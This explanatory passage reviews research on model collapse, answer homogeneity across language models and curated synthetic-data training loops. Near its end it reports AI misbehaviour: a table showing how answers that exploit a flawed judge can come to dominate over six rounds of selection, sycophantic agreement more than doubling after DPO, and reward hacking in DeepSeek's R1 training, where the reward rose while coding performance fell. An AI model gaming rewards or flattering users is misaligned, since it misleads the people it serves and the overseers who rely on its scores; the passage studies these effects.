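If developers use similar judges to select data, their models may move towards similar answers without training on each other's output. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar current models' answers are by sampling 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. Similarity was the cosine between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

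They also collected 25 human judgements for each of many answers and answer pairs. Reward models and other automated judges matched human judgements less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Using such a judge to select answers can therefore replace people's varied tastes with the judge's own ranking.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much the similarity figures prove. The original study compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score close to 0.1. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so even when their ideas differ, they score above 0.8 between 20 and 32 per cent of the time. Pairs of answers to the same prompt in the original data did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all the repetition.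 In the new sample, models asked for a metaphor about time mentioned a river in 80.5 per cent of their answers. Without a matched sample of human answers, nobody can say whether people would repeat themselves less.

Neither study shows that selection caused the similarity, because both examined only finished models. A direct test would measure the variety of one model's answers before and after each round. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but say secrecy about training makes it hard to tell. Shared synthetic data is possible, since DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples it had used for R1. The 2026 reanalysis found that different prompting reliably raised the variety of answers, so the models could still produce less common answers, which would have vanished by the end of a long loop.

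### Are the collapse experiments realistic?

In their 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions of model collapse depend on conditions unlike real pretraining. They expect developers to use more computing power and more and better data in each generation, and synthetic data to accumulate alongside real data even as the real share falls. They hold some reassuring results to the same standard. Bertrand and colleagues' stability proof, for example, starts each model from its predecessor's weights, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model trained that way.

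They also argue that total collapse would take too long to matter. If each model exactly reproduces a finite sample of the previous model's outputs, the expected number of rounds until only one output remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the initial distribution. Given an estimated quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

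But rare outputs disappear long before the last round, and the position paper itself predicts that some will be lost. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) treats this loss as the central danger for language, where it is harder to notice than distortions in pictures. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* also points out that a developer runs only one chain of models, so a stable average over many chains offers little reassurance.

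The source of synthetic data may matter more than its share of the training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. A model collapses if errors can reach it, directly or through other models, from a group of models without stable sources. Distilling R1 into six smaller models is therefore much safer than a closed loop, as long as their output isn't used to train R1's successors.

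The main difficulty for curated loops is that the position paper's conditions describe pretraining. The paper acknowledges that critics may object to the omission of other settings. Post-training samples are much smaller, and rejection sampling often keeps only one answer per prompt. A learner that memorised each prompt separately would lose all variety in its answers to that prompt in one round. Real models lose less because they generalise across prompts.

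Accumulating data across training rounds protects a model less when a curator selects the data, because accumulation averages out random errors but only slows the effect of a fixed bias in the selection. In Llama 3's post-training, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference comparisons it had collected but used mainly the latest ones for DPO.

### What a few rounds can change

Most of the slow effects in the theory, including sampling errors, shifts in users' tastes and weak learner biases, take more than six rounds to build up unless something accelerates them. The early gains from a moderately biased verifier appear within a few rounds. The balance points of many mixed loops also appear this early, as in the two-output example with half reference data.

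Whether rare exploits have time to spread depends mostly on the pool size $K$. Suppose a fixed judge always gives its highest score to a kind of answer that exploits a flaw in its scoring. With strict best-of-$K$ selection and a perfect learner, the share of such answers grows from $e$ to $1-(1-e)^{K^t}$ after $t$ rounds.

| Initial share of exploit | Pool size | After 1 round | After 3 | After 6 |
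|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 93% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 30 | 0.003% | 2.7% | 100% |

*(Rounded.)*

Such exploits remain rare after a single round, but six rounds at Llama 3's pool sizes could make them dominant. If reference data makes up half of each training set and contains the exploit at its original rate, the 63 per cent in the table falls to 1.7 per cent. Fresh human comparisons also help if they train the judge to recognise the exploit before it becomes common.

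Early results can also be misleading. In Guo and colleagues' unfiltered LLaMA loop, the score for how consistently similar meanings took similar forms peaked at 0.47 in the third round but ended lower than it started. The quality-filtered loop reached only 0.48, so a test that stopped after three rounds could have made the unfiltered loop look nearly as good. The score also rose and fell when the loop started from text with completely regular grammar, which suggests that the early rise wasn't just the removal of noise.

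Other loops decline sooner. *R-Diverse* (2026) tested R-Zero, a self-play method that trains a model on mathematics problems generated during the loop. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's score fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five. A version that penalised recycled problems and repeated skills improved in all five rounds. Varied wording was not enough to keep the loop improving, because differently worded problems can still test the same skill.

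An unwanted trait can also grow in a single stage. The study of sycophantic agreement found that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and later reinforcement learning did not remove the behavior. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. In an example run DeepSeek published, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.
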